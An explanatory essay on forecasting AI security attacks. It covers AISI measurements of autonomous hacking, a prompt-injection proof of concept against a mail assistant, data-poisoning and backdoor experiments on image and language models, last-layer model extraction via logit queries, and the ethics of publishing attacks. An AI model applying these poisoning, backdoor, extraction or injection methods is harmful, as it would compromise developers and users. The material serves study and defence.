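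The researchers tested the model on Symantec security records collected in July 2013, which covered up to three years of attacks on each of more than a million machines. They paired attacks on the same machine and checked whether the later attack exploited the same vulnerability as the earlier one. More than two years passed before attacks on a new vulnerability outnumbered attacks on the old one, and attackers took about three to four years to switch completely. Among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20 per cent still used the same exploit.

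The one clear exception is Internet Explorer 7, where attackers used two different vulnerabilities and the model predicts only one. This case supports the theory, because the published code for the second exploit was essentially the first with its parts rearranged and its variables renamed, so *C* was close to zero.

*Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) reports shorter intervals from a Russian cybercrime market that Allodi and his colleagues infiltrated. Sellers there typically replaced an exploit after six months, and the slowest replacement took around two years. Allodi considers this consistent with the Symantec data, though the two sources measure different things, because a seller can advertise a new exploit long before most buyers stop using the old one.

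How far this evidence applies to AI is uncertain. It covers untargeted attacks on internet users, and Allodi warns that targeted attackers adapt their tools to the victim. A state that wants one ministry's mail may not care whether an attack would be profitable against a million machines. The data are also more than a decade old and come only from one company's customers. Most importantly, Allodi and colleagues measured how quickly attackers replace one software exploit with another. Attackers may well take longer to adopt a whole new class of attack. SQL injection took about a decade to reach broad use, if the IBM manager's dates were right.

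### How fast AI is changing the cost

In the work-averse model, the attacker delays because new exploits take a lot of work to develop. AI models that can find and exploit flaws on their own would reduce that work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to measure how quickly these models are improving.

AISI gives a model a set of hacking tasks and compares its results with the time a human expert would need for each. It then estimates the length of task that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to its May 2026 report *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and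 OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend implied.

These numbers are rough. Only six tasks were as long as eight hours. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It also limited how much text each model could process per task, which made the models comparable but understated what they could do. AISI warns that the fitted curve is not a prediction.

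A five-year forecast is fragile because the gap between the two estimates widens with time. Over two years, a doubling time of eight months multiplies task length by 8, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by about 34. Over five years, the factors are about 180 and 7,000. Forecasters using the November and February estimates would therefore disagree by a factor of four about 2028 and by nearly forty about 2031.

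AISI also tests models on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In the May tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed both existing ranges, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, so AISI built harder ones. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the hardest, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

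Zero Energy, AISI's cyber range, imitates a research company with strong security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models received only the objective of obtaining an administrator's password hash and worked out new techniques themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, but The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as saying it was "solved the first time we used it".

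A criminal could not simply buy the same result for $168, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

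Safeguards matter less once models with similar abilities are free to download, since anyone who runs a model on their own machines can try to remove its safeguards. AISI found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks through most of 2025, and the gap has since narrowed.

### An official forecast against events

In May 2025 the NCSC published an assessment of how AI would affect the cyber threat up to 2027. Its probability terms come from a fixed British intelligence scale, on which "almost certain" means at least 95 per cent and "realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 per cent. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly continue to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, and that attacks would become more frequent and intense as a result. It also expected AI to shorten the time between the disclosure of a vulnerability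 and its exploitation, which had already fallen to days. UKAuthority's *NCSC sounds warning over AI threat to critical national infrastructure* also reports a realistic possibility that critical systems would be more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.

Events by December 2026 were consistent with the NCSC's forecast. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, and Haigh now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". But three incidents don't establish a rate, and Haigh's advice doesn't measure how fast attackers move.

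The forecast was also hard to disprove. Nobody can check a predicted increase in frequency and intensity without a starting figure, and a probability of 40 to 50 per cent is compatible with either outcome. The NCSC had made a similar forecast in January 2024, judging that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. Officials were less successful at predicting the pace of progress. According to the Jakarta Post's account of the Zero Energy test, that pace surprised AISI, even though AISI had been measuring progress for at least a year.

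One of the NCSC's newer forecasts is easier to check because it specifies an event and a country. In November 2026 the agency said it was "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK, according to The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years*. The deadline is less clear, because the article gives it as both "by 2028" and "before 2028". Someone would also have to decide what counts as AI-powered.

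### Whether two to five years is still right

When an attack will become practical depends on which precondition is missing. If the attack already works but needs weeks of skilled labour, a forecast of several years now looks too long. By AISI's February estimate, the length of task a model can handle grows about sixfold in a year, and downloadable models follow some months later. That rate may change, but defenders would be wise to treat such an attack as perhaps a year away.

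Better models do much less to hasten attacks on products that are not yet sold or widely used. Better models alone won't lead millions of people to let an assistant send their email, and an agent that relies on a world model has to be on sale before anyone can attack it. A horizon of two to five years is still reasonable for these attacks. Evidence that mass attackers are slow to change their methods also supports this estimate, but less strongly than it did in 2013, because that slowness depended on the cost of new exploits.

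The time defenders need has not obviously shrunk to match. AISI notes that defenders report significant advances in using AI to find flaws, but somebody still has to install the fixes and replace equipment that no longer receives any. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the defence think tank RUSI, reports the NCSC's view, given by its chief executive at a RUSI conference, that attackers will likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. An operator that needs five years to replace such technology cannot finish by then and has to isolate it in the meantime.

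Researchers have good reason to study attacks that are five years away when the defence takes that long to build, though they have much less reason to trust a date forecast that far ahead. AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time by almost half in three months, so forecasts that depend on AI capability need revising several times a year.

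## How a proof-of-concept attack is designed and what it proves

Researchers can test some preconditions of a future attack today, and the most convincing test is often to carry out a harmless version of the attack. If they design this proof of concept to answer a particular question, it can replace one guess in a forecast with a measurement.

### Designing the demonstration

In the mail assistant example, a vendor who sees no danger is assuming that a stranger's message cannot make the assistant send private mail to an address the user never chose. To refute this, the researcher only has to show that one message can make one assistant forward one private email to such an address. To claim that thieves could steal the contents of thousands of mailboxes, the researcher would also need evidence about spam filters, sending limits and how people use the product, and a critic could dispute any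 of it.

The researcher can test the attack without involving anyone else by opening two email accounts, filling one with invented emails and sending the hostile message from the other. This limits what the test can show, because a harmless version leaves out the steps that would do the harm. A mailbox of invented emails doesn't show how the assistant would behave in a real one, where the hostile message would sit among thousands of others.

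Because the model's response varies, the researcher sends the message many times and reports how often it works. Even a long run of failures doesn't rule the attack out, since an attacker can keep trying. The researcher should also report the cost and say what it covers, because a total of service fees is easy to calculate but leaves out the weeks of skilled work before the first success.

Then the researcher changes one condition at a time until the attack stops working. They might move the instruction into an attachment, switch to a newer model, or have the assistant ask before it sends anything. The change that stops the attack shows defenders what it depends on. The researcher also needs to test a message without the instruction as a control. If the assistant still forwards mail, the assistant is faulty and the test hasn't demonstrated an attack.

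### Poisoned images from expired domains

Many developers train image models on datasets that list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses, each with a caption for the image. Maintainers leave out the images because of storage, privacy and copyright, so anyone training on such a dataset has to download them from the original websites.

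Researchers had written hundreds of papers on what poisoned data does to a model, generally assuming that an attacker could get the data into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They noticed that when a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. The dataset's list of image addresses stays the same, but everyone who downloads the images from then on gets the buyer's versions. The attacker in their threat model has little skill or money, knows only the published list and cannot change the captions.

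*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* first estimates what it would cost an attacker to buy expired domains that had hosted a dataset's images. The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres on two dates, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought a year's control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Another dataset, COYO-700M, came out during the research. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the list, and some of the domains had expired in the meantime, so on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1 per cent of its images for less than $1,000.

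Controlling these images is useful to an attacker only if people still download the datasets. To check, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests that arrived, about 15 million a month. To separate real downloads from other traffic, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's images on their domains, and if those images made up at least half of its requests. For one dataset of 3.3 million images, only 64 of the 2,401 IP addresses that visited each month met both criteria. Even so, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They did not poison any, because their servers returned a standard "not found" error for every image request. A notice on each site offered to return the domain to its former owner.

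The researchers then tested whether such a small share of the data could change a model. On their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images for each target, which is 0.00025 per cent of LAION-400M, and trained a model on the altered dataset. The model mislabelled six of the ten pictures they had targeted. They also targeted ten harmless pictures so that an image generator's safety filter would classify them as indecent, and this worked for about nine. All these results come from a single trained model, so the rates are rough.

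The experiment refuted the datasets' users' largely unexamined assumption that the image at a web address is still the one the maintainer saw. The reviewers accepted the paper for a security conference but objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and therefore exposes no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked the checks, and that SQL injection also works only where developers neglect a known remedy. This is a good answer, because the paper's claim was about what people do in practice. Three more datasets were released without the checks even after the researchers had made their paper public.

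The researchers were more cautious with Wikipedia, which many developers use to train language models. Developers download periodic snapshots of it, so a vandal who edits an article just before a snapshot can get the edit into the training data even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page. The researchers thought it would be unethical to try this, so they studied 18 months of past edits and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of the English articles. This estimate is much less certain than the $60 figure because it ignores limits on how fast one person can edit. The researchers expected such limits and bans to keep a real attacker below it.

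An attacker who can post comments doesn't need to buy a domain to poison training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training, and finds comments on 3.4 per cent of them. It concludes that attackers could poison language models through public comments, but not through automatically placed advertisements. It also finds that only some kinds of poison survive if developers have a model rewrite the text before training on it.

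### Do larger models need more poison?

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must supply a fixed share of a model's training text, and one group set that share at 0.1 per cent. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Comment sections would be of little use for planting that much text. Because developers train larger models on more text, the assumption also implied that larger models were harder to poison.

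Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to see whether the amount of clean data mattered when the model's size stayed the same. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text and repeated every combination three times.

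The implanted behaviour was harmless. The model was to write gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared, and to write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. Anthropic explains that gibberish is easy to measure and that the researchers could test for it as soon as a model had finished its main training. They could have reliably measured a backdoor that produces insecure code only after training the model further to write code.

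To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts of ordinary text with and without the trigger, then compared the *perplexity* (how unpredictable the tokens are) of the continuations. Text is noticeably worse once perplexity rises by 50. For every model size, 250 poisoned documents raised it by more than 200, while the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

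A single success can refute the claim that an attack is impossible, but a claim about what holds across model sizes needs much more variation. Souly and colleagues therefore tried a different behaviour on a different model. They resumed the training of Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. (When many of them fell into the same training step, the model needed more.)

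They found the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that turns a finished language model into an assistant. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones they needed.

They also found conditions that weakened the attack. More training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia, and a simulated round of safety training reduced its success almost to zero. The second result may overstate how well safety training works as a defence, because the simulated training taught Pythia to answer German questions in English, which directly opposes the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may not happen to train against it.

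Souly and colleagues do not claim to have shown a complete attack, because they did not show that a backdoor from the main training would survive realistic later training. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents, and Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models. Anthropic also argues that attackers have always been limited less by the number of documents than by the difficulty of getting any document they control into the training set. The experiment skipped this step because the researchers put the documents there themselves.

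*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether backdoors planted during a model's main training survive when the model is later trained as an AI agent for command-line tasks. One of two ways of writing the poisoned documents produced a backdoor that survived three further stages of clean training, in models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, while the other produced a much weaker one. The surviving backdoor hardly showed at the end of the main training because the model had not yet learned the chat format in which the agent would work. A developer who tested for it only at that point would probably have missed it.

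This makes the threat more serious, but the poison made up 0.1 per cent of the training data. That is about 600 times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of the largest model in the 2025 experiment. Neither experiment shows that 250 documents are enough to create a backdoor that lasts.

### The last layer of a secret model

In model extraction, the attacker has no access to training and can only send queries. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) set out to show that such an attacker could recover some of a large commercial model's parameters, namely those in its last layer. Earlier researchers had recovered complete networks by querying them, but only small networks of a simple type. By 2024 OpenAI and Google no longer published the sizes of their leading models, and customers could reach those models only through an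 API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Before the paper, it was reasonable to assume that the API kept a large model's parameters secret.

To generate the next token, a language model first condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's *hidden dimension*, or width, and is usually a few thousand. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix **W** to give each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. The vocabulary size *l* can be around 100,000.

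To see why this reveals the width, suppose a tiny model has *h* = 2 and *l* = 3, and its last layer turns the hidden numbers (*a*, *b*) into the three scores (*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*). Whatever the user types, the third score is the sum of the other two. An outsider who has seen the answers (1, 2, 3) and (4, 1, 5) can build every later answer by adding multiples of them. For example, (5, 3, 8) is their sum. All the answers lie on a two-dimensional plane in three-dimensional space, so the outsider learns that *h* is 2 without seeing *a* or *b*.

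For a real model, the attacker collects the scores from *n* different prompts and puts them side by side in a matrix **Q**. Then

**Q** = **W** × **H**

where the columns of **H** are the *n* hidden lists. The rank of **Q**, which is the number of its columns that are truly independent, cannot exceed *h*. Once the attacker has sent more than *h* varied prompts, the rank almost always equals *h* and stops growing.

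Computers round their numbers, so no column is an exact combination of the others. The researchers therefore used a standard method, singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in the data and measures how far the data extends along each. These measurements fall sharply where the real directions end and rounding errors begin, so the attacker counts the ones before the drop to find the model's width. The researchers checked the method on six open models whose width they knew, and for five of them the result was exact or off by one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

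The same calculation also recovers the last layer's weight matrix, **W**, but only multiplied by an unknown square matrix, **G**. The attacker therefore has the layer in different coordinates from the original and doesn't know how to convert it back.

The researchers knew of no commercial service that showed its customers all the logits. But OpenAI's API reported the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers raised the logits of a few tokens at a time until every token had appeared in the top five, and worked out the original logits from the reported probabilities. This took a great many queries, but they cost little.

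| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Queries to find it | Cost to find it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

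OpenAI had given permission in advance and confirmed that all five dimensions were correct, a check that a real attacker would not have. At OpenAI's request, the researchers did not publish the last two dimensions. To protect the weights, they estimated the cost of extracting the last layer of the three newer models without extracting it, and they deleted the data they had collected.

The researchers also considered how the attack would work against stricter APIs. If an API reported no probabilities, their best method needed 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25, about 15 times as many. Every version they built needed the option to adjust scores, so the companies learned from the experiment which feature to restrict, and both later restricted it. Carlini (2024) recalls in *Why I attack* that someone else found the same attack independently and published it a week later.

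Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last layer. They also saw no obvious way to extend the attack deeper, because the argument about rank doesn't apply to the rest of the model, which is not linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer further down and finds that the model's answers can reveal a narrow layer beneath the last one. Like the hidden dimension, this is information about the model's shape. Meanwhile, work has continued on defenses against the original attack, and *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes disturbing the logits slightly so that nobody can estimate their rank.

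### What a demonstration leaves open

An attack can be cheap without anyone wanting to carry it out. In the image study, Carlini and colleagues checked two datasets for earlier attacks by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one suspicious domain, which its new owner was using to show advertisements. Two datasets cannot rule out an attack elsewhere, but the opportunity had existed for years and was easy to exploit. Extraction is an even clearer example, since it is hard to say who would pay for the last layer of a language model alone.

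None of the three teams faced a defender who was trying to stop them. OpenAI knew about the extraction in advance. A customer who sent 40 million strange queries without warning might hit a limit or attract attention, although the researchers caution that attackers can often evade systems that look for suspicious queries. Souly and colleagues didn't have to evade a data filter, which might well detect several hundred random tokens in a row.

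*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI models that companies offer as online services, records for each of 25 attack classes whether at least one study confirmed it on a service in commercial use. This is valuable because an attack that works on a laboratory model may fail on a product. But if the company agreed to the attack, its success does not show that it would work against a company watching for it.

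The steps of an attack may also work separately and fail together. Carlini and colleagues showed that they could control images which other people were downloading, and then that such images could corrupt a model on their own machines. For good ethical reasons they never joined the two. A real victim might discard the images while cleaning the data, or train on only part of the dataset. (The most downloaded tool for such datasets cannot tell the researchers what its users did next.)

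A proof of concept also doesn't show how an attack compares with the alternatives unless the researcher tests those too. Someone who wants a cheap copy of a commercial model can train a smaller model on its answers, which *From Models to Services* calls functional imitation. The copy is inexact, but unlike a stolen last layer, it can answer questions. Carlini and colleagues left open whether their attack adds anything to the danger of imitation. To find out, a researcher would have to test both methods with the same goal and budget, and none of the three experiments made that comparison.

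## The case for publishing before attackers act, and the case against

A researcher who has built a proof of concept for an attack that nobody yet uses must decide whether to publish it. Publication may give defenders time to prepare, but may also give attackers an idea they would not have had. Security researchers have argued about this for decades, mostly about ordinary software, and many now apply the same arguments to AI systems.

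### Silence is also a choice

Aycock and Maurushat set out the possibilities in a table that pairs what the researcher does with what the adversary does. Leaving aside mistaken predictions, which have no effect, it comes to roughly this:

| | Researcher never thinks of the attack | Researcher knows of it but stays silent | Researcher publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary never uses it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
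| Adversary thinks of it independently and uses it | Defenders can only react | Defenders can only react, though the researcher could have warned them | Defenders have had a chance to prepare |
| Adversary learns of it from the publication and uses it | Impossible | Impossible | Defenders have had a chance to prepare, but the researcher has helped the adversary |

People who accuse a conference speaker of giving virus writers ideas worry that an adversary will use an attack because it was presented. Aycock and Maurushat reply that a researcher cannot decide whether to publish based on that possibility alone. Staying silent doesn't stop an adversary from thinking of the attack. Even when an adversary seems to have copied a paper, nobody can know whether they would have developed the attack anyway.

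Aycock and Maurushat then argue that silence is itself an action, because a researcher who could publish has deliberately chosen not to, and others can judge that choice like any other. They quote Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to be injured. If an adversary later discovers the unpublished attack, users will have no defence. Aycock and Maurushat require that a researcher's actions leave users safer, or at least no worse off, so they conclude that the researcher should publish.

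Advocates of early publication are right that silence is a choice, but it doesn't follow that publishing is the better one. Their conclusion depends on the case where an adversary finds the attack alone. They set aside the case where the adversary learns it from the paper, because nobody can know whether that will happen. The first case is just as uncertain, so uncertainty isn't a reason to ignore only the second. The researcher has to estimate how likely each is.

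The argument also depends on assumptions, which Aycock and Maurushat state openly. They assume that a defence is possible, that the researcher releases no attack code, and that nothing escapes from the laboratory. They also count a talk at an anti-virus or academic security conference as limited disclosure, because most of the audience are legitimate researchers, but they would not count a talk at a hacker conference that way. AI security research often doesn't meet these conditions. Anyone can read most of the papers online, some teams release their code, and some of the attacks have no known complete defence.

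### Five reasons to publish

The most obvious reason to publish is that defenders can't fix a problem they don't know about. Carlini and his co-authors warned the maintainers of image datasets about an attack that used expired domains, and the maintainers added integrity checks before the paper came out. But this is a reason to tell the maintainers, who could have added the checks without a paper. Publication does more than a private warning when the researcher can't contact all the defenders, for example because some won't start building a dataset until next year.

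The case for publishing is stronger for a class of attack than for a single bug. In his first research project, Carlini and his future doctoral supervisor found that more than half of the Chrome extensions they studied were vulnerable. They reported the flaws to the developers and waited for fixes, then published because other developers would keep making the same mistakes. Such warnings do not always work, as the long survival of SQL injection shows, but without them each developer has to discover the weakness separately.

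Researchers also argue that someone else will find the attack. Carlini says this about his last-layer attack, which a second team published a week later. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* applies the argument to governments that keep flaws secret for espionage, since criminals can find the same flaws and exploit them until they are patched.

The value of publishing an attack early depends partly on who else would have found it. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which examines the Chromium and Firefox browsers, ties the value of a report partly to the chance that attackers would have exploited the flaw before another well-meaning person reported it. If another honest researcher would have published the same attack a week later, the first team's paper gave defenders only one extra week.

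Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, reject one version of the rediscovery argument. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and disregard the likelihood that another group will publish. Otherwise each team can tell itself that its own paper makes no difference, and they all publish something they would all have preferred to keep quiet. Researchers still have to consider the chance that attackers will find the attack by themselves, because this objection doesn't apply to it.

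Publication can also help users directly when it shows that a protection doesn't work, because they can stop relying on it. Glaze, a tool from Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago, alters artists' pictures slightly so that models trained on them will perform badly. Carlini co-wrote a paper showing how to defeat it. He gave Zhao's group a draft to check for errors but saw no point in waiting for a fix, because artists cannot recall pictures they have already posted, and delay might lead more of them to post pictures with a broken protection.

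The paper did nothing for artists who had already posted their work. Carlini treats that damage as done, but this is true only if people who want the pictures would have worked out the method without his help. They may well have, since he describes it as quite simple. The case for publishing also depends on users being able to stop using the vulnerable system. As a first-year student at Berkeley, Carlini found a flaw that would have let him change other students' enrolment, or even withdraw them from the university. The people who had built the system were long gone, and students had to use it. He kept quiet for four years because publishing would have helped attackers at once and done nothing for the students.

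Finally, publication may force a vendor to act. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) summarizes a study by Arora and colleagues, who found that immediate publication made vendors patch sooner and more likely to patch at all. It also increased attacks, so the public may still have been worse off overall. Aycock and Maurushat add that a vendor might be liable to its customers for negligence if it learns of a threat from a reliable publication and deliberately ignores it. When they wrote, courts had hardly tested such claims.

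There is less support for the idea that embarrassment makes vendors write safer software in the first place. In the 2004 workshop paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla found no good data for it and some anecdotes against it. A vendor may be even harder to embarrass over an attack that has not yet hurt any customers.

### A rule for comparing the risks

A small calculation shows how these reasons depend on one another. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let

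- *q* be the chance that attackers use the attack if nobody publishes it,
- *r* be the amount by which publication increases that chance,
- *f* be the share of the harm that early preparation prevents.

Suppose the attack would do harm *H* to defenders who had no warning. If the researcher stays silent, the expected harm is *qH*. If the researcher publishes, the chance of an attack rises to *q* + *r*, but each attack does only (1 − *f*)*H* of harm. Publishing therefore lowers the expected harm when

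(*q* + *r*)(1 − *f*) < *q*

Dividing both sides by *q* + *r* and rearranging gives

*f* > *r* / (*q* + *r*)

Publishing an attack before anyone uses it reduces harm overall only if the preparation it allows prevents a larger share of the harm than the share of the total risk that comes from the publication itself.

If attackers would probably find the attack anyway, so that *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If they would probably never think of it, so that *q* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.3, the threshold is 0.3/0.35, or about 0.86. If preparation would prevent half of the harm in both cases, publishing reduces the expected harm from 0.5*H* to 0.35*H* in the first case but raises it from 0.05*H* to 0.175*H* in the second.

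Under this rule, a more original attack is harder to justify publishing, even though researchers and conferences prize originality. The arguments that others will find the attack and that defenders can fix it are also strongest together. If *q* is high but no defence exists, *f* is zero and publishing still does harm whenever *r* is above zero.

Nobody can measure *q* or *r* for a single attack. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that full disclosure of software flaws makes a first attack more likely and spreads attacks faster, so *r* is probably not zero. AI may be increasing both. A model that can work out an attack unaided, as OpenAI's models did on AISI's test network, makes independent discovery more likely, which raises *q*. It could also help an unskilled reader turn a paper into a working attack, which would raise *r*.

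The rule leaves out timing. A paper might not change whether attackers ever use a method, but it might cause them to start three years earlier. *f* also stays close to zero until defenders have had enough lead time.

The rule also treats every attack as equally harmful and adds up the harm regardless of who suffers it. Publication may turn a method used by a few skilled spies into one that thousands of petty criminals can use, which would change *H* as well. A large company may have a defence within a week, while a small one that bought the same model has no security staff and remains exposed. Publishing could then reduce total harm and benefit the researcher, who gains a paper, but leave the small company's customers worse off.

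The calculation also leaves out a third option, telling only the vendor, which may achieve most of *f* while adding very little to *r*.

### Rescorla's doubt

Rescorla's main argument was that disclosing ordinary software flaws might do more harm than good. He considered a researcher who is the first to find a flaw. If an attacker finds it first instead, a small group exploits it privately, at a cost to victims of *C*priv. Eventually somebody notices, the vendor issues a patch, and other attackers learn about the flaw. They exploit it on machines that owners are slow to patch, at a further cost of *C*pub.

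A researcher who reports the flaw prevents the private phase but brings on the public one, because attackers learn of the flaw when the patch comes out. Disclosure therefore costs *C*pub for certain. Silence costs nothing unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, which happens with probability *p*, and then it costs *C*priv + *C*pub. Disclosure reduces the expected cost only if

*p*(*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

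If private exploitation does a quarter as much damage as public exploitation, *p* has to be above 0.8. This is a special case of the rule in the previous section, in which disclosure makes attacks certain, so *q* + *r* = 1, and early preparation prevents only the damage from private exploitation.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla looked at how quickly researchers were using up the supply of flaws, because two people are unlikely to find the same flaw in a program that contains an enormous number of them. He took the dates of 1,391 flaws from a public database and examined four operating systems separately, including Windows NT 4.0. He found no clear sign that people discovered fewer flaws as a program aged. On assumptions that favoured disclosure, half of the flaws would be found in about two and a half years.

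He added that delay has some value even if attackers eventually find every flaw, because most people would rather suffer a given loss later than now. If future losses count for 3 per cent less with each year of delay, discovery by attackers would have to be about 12 per cent more harmful than disclosure today for disclosure to be the better choice. He doubted that it was, since attackers who exploit a flaw widely tend to get caught doing so.

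Critics disputed the estimate of *p*. On a mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon told Rescorla that in his experience people do tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla agreed that the question was open. Ozment pointed out that the database had unreliable dates for when flaws first appeared and when people found them, and that it did not account for how many people were looking. He found that people often rediscovered flaws in Microsoft products fairly quickly. Later studies found rediscovery rates from under 6 per cent to almost 20 per cent, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop.

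Later studies give less support to Rescorla's other premise, that finding flaws hardly reduces the number that remain. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence of a decline in flaws in the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. Both programs became more secure, although the researchers concluded that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

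These findings weaken Rescorla's case but don't settle it. If *p* is 0.2, his inequality still requires private exploitation to do more than four times as much damage as public exploitation. *C*pub has probably changed more than *p*. Rescorla wrote that disclosure would look better if automatic patching became common, and many programs now update themselves.

Rescorla's argument is also weaker against future threat research, because he confined it mainly to new examples of known kinds of flaw. He wrote that research into new classes of vulnerability "may very well be worthwhile". Ariel Waissbein had similarly argued to him on the mailing list that the benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes, builds a theory around them and finds a general solution. Somebody who describes an attack class before anyone uses it is trying to do that. The danger Rescorla described remains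 if attackers read the description and developers take years to act on it.

### Swire's two slogans

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, started from two slogans. Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while American posters in the Second World War warned that "loose lips sink ships". Swire, a law professor, asked when each is right, and sorted situations by how much disclosure helps each side:

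| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Help to attackers corresponds roughly to *r* in the rule above, and help to defenders to *f*. The open-source and military cases are easy to decide, but the information-sharing case troubles researchers because the same facts help both attackers and defenders.

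Swire explains the clash between the slogans by arguing that secrecy works best against a first attack. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* gives the example of a hidden pit, which may catch the first attacker but not later ones who know where it is. Attackers can easily probe a firewall or a copy of mass-market software many times, so whatever its designers hide is unlikely to stay hidden.

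A company that lets anyone query its language model should expect strangers to find the model's weaknesses, even if it keeps quiet about them. Secrecy about how a developer selects and filters training data could protect the developer for longer against data poisoning, because an attacker who plants documents may have to wait months for a developer to train on them and may never learn whether they had any effect.

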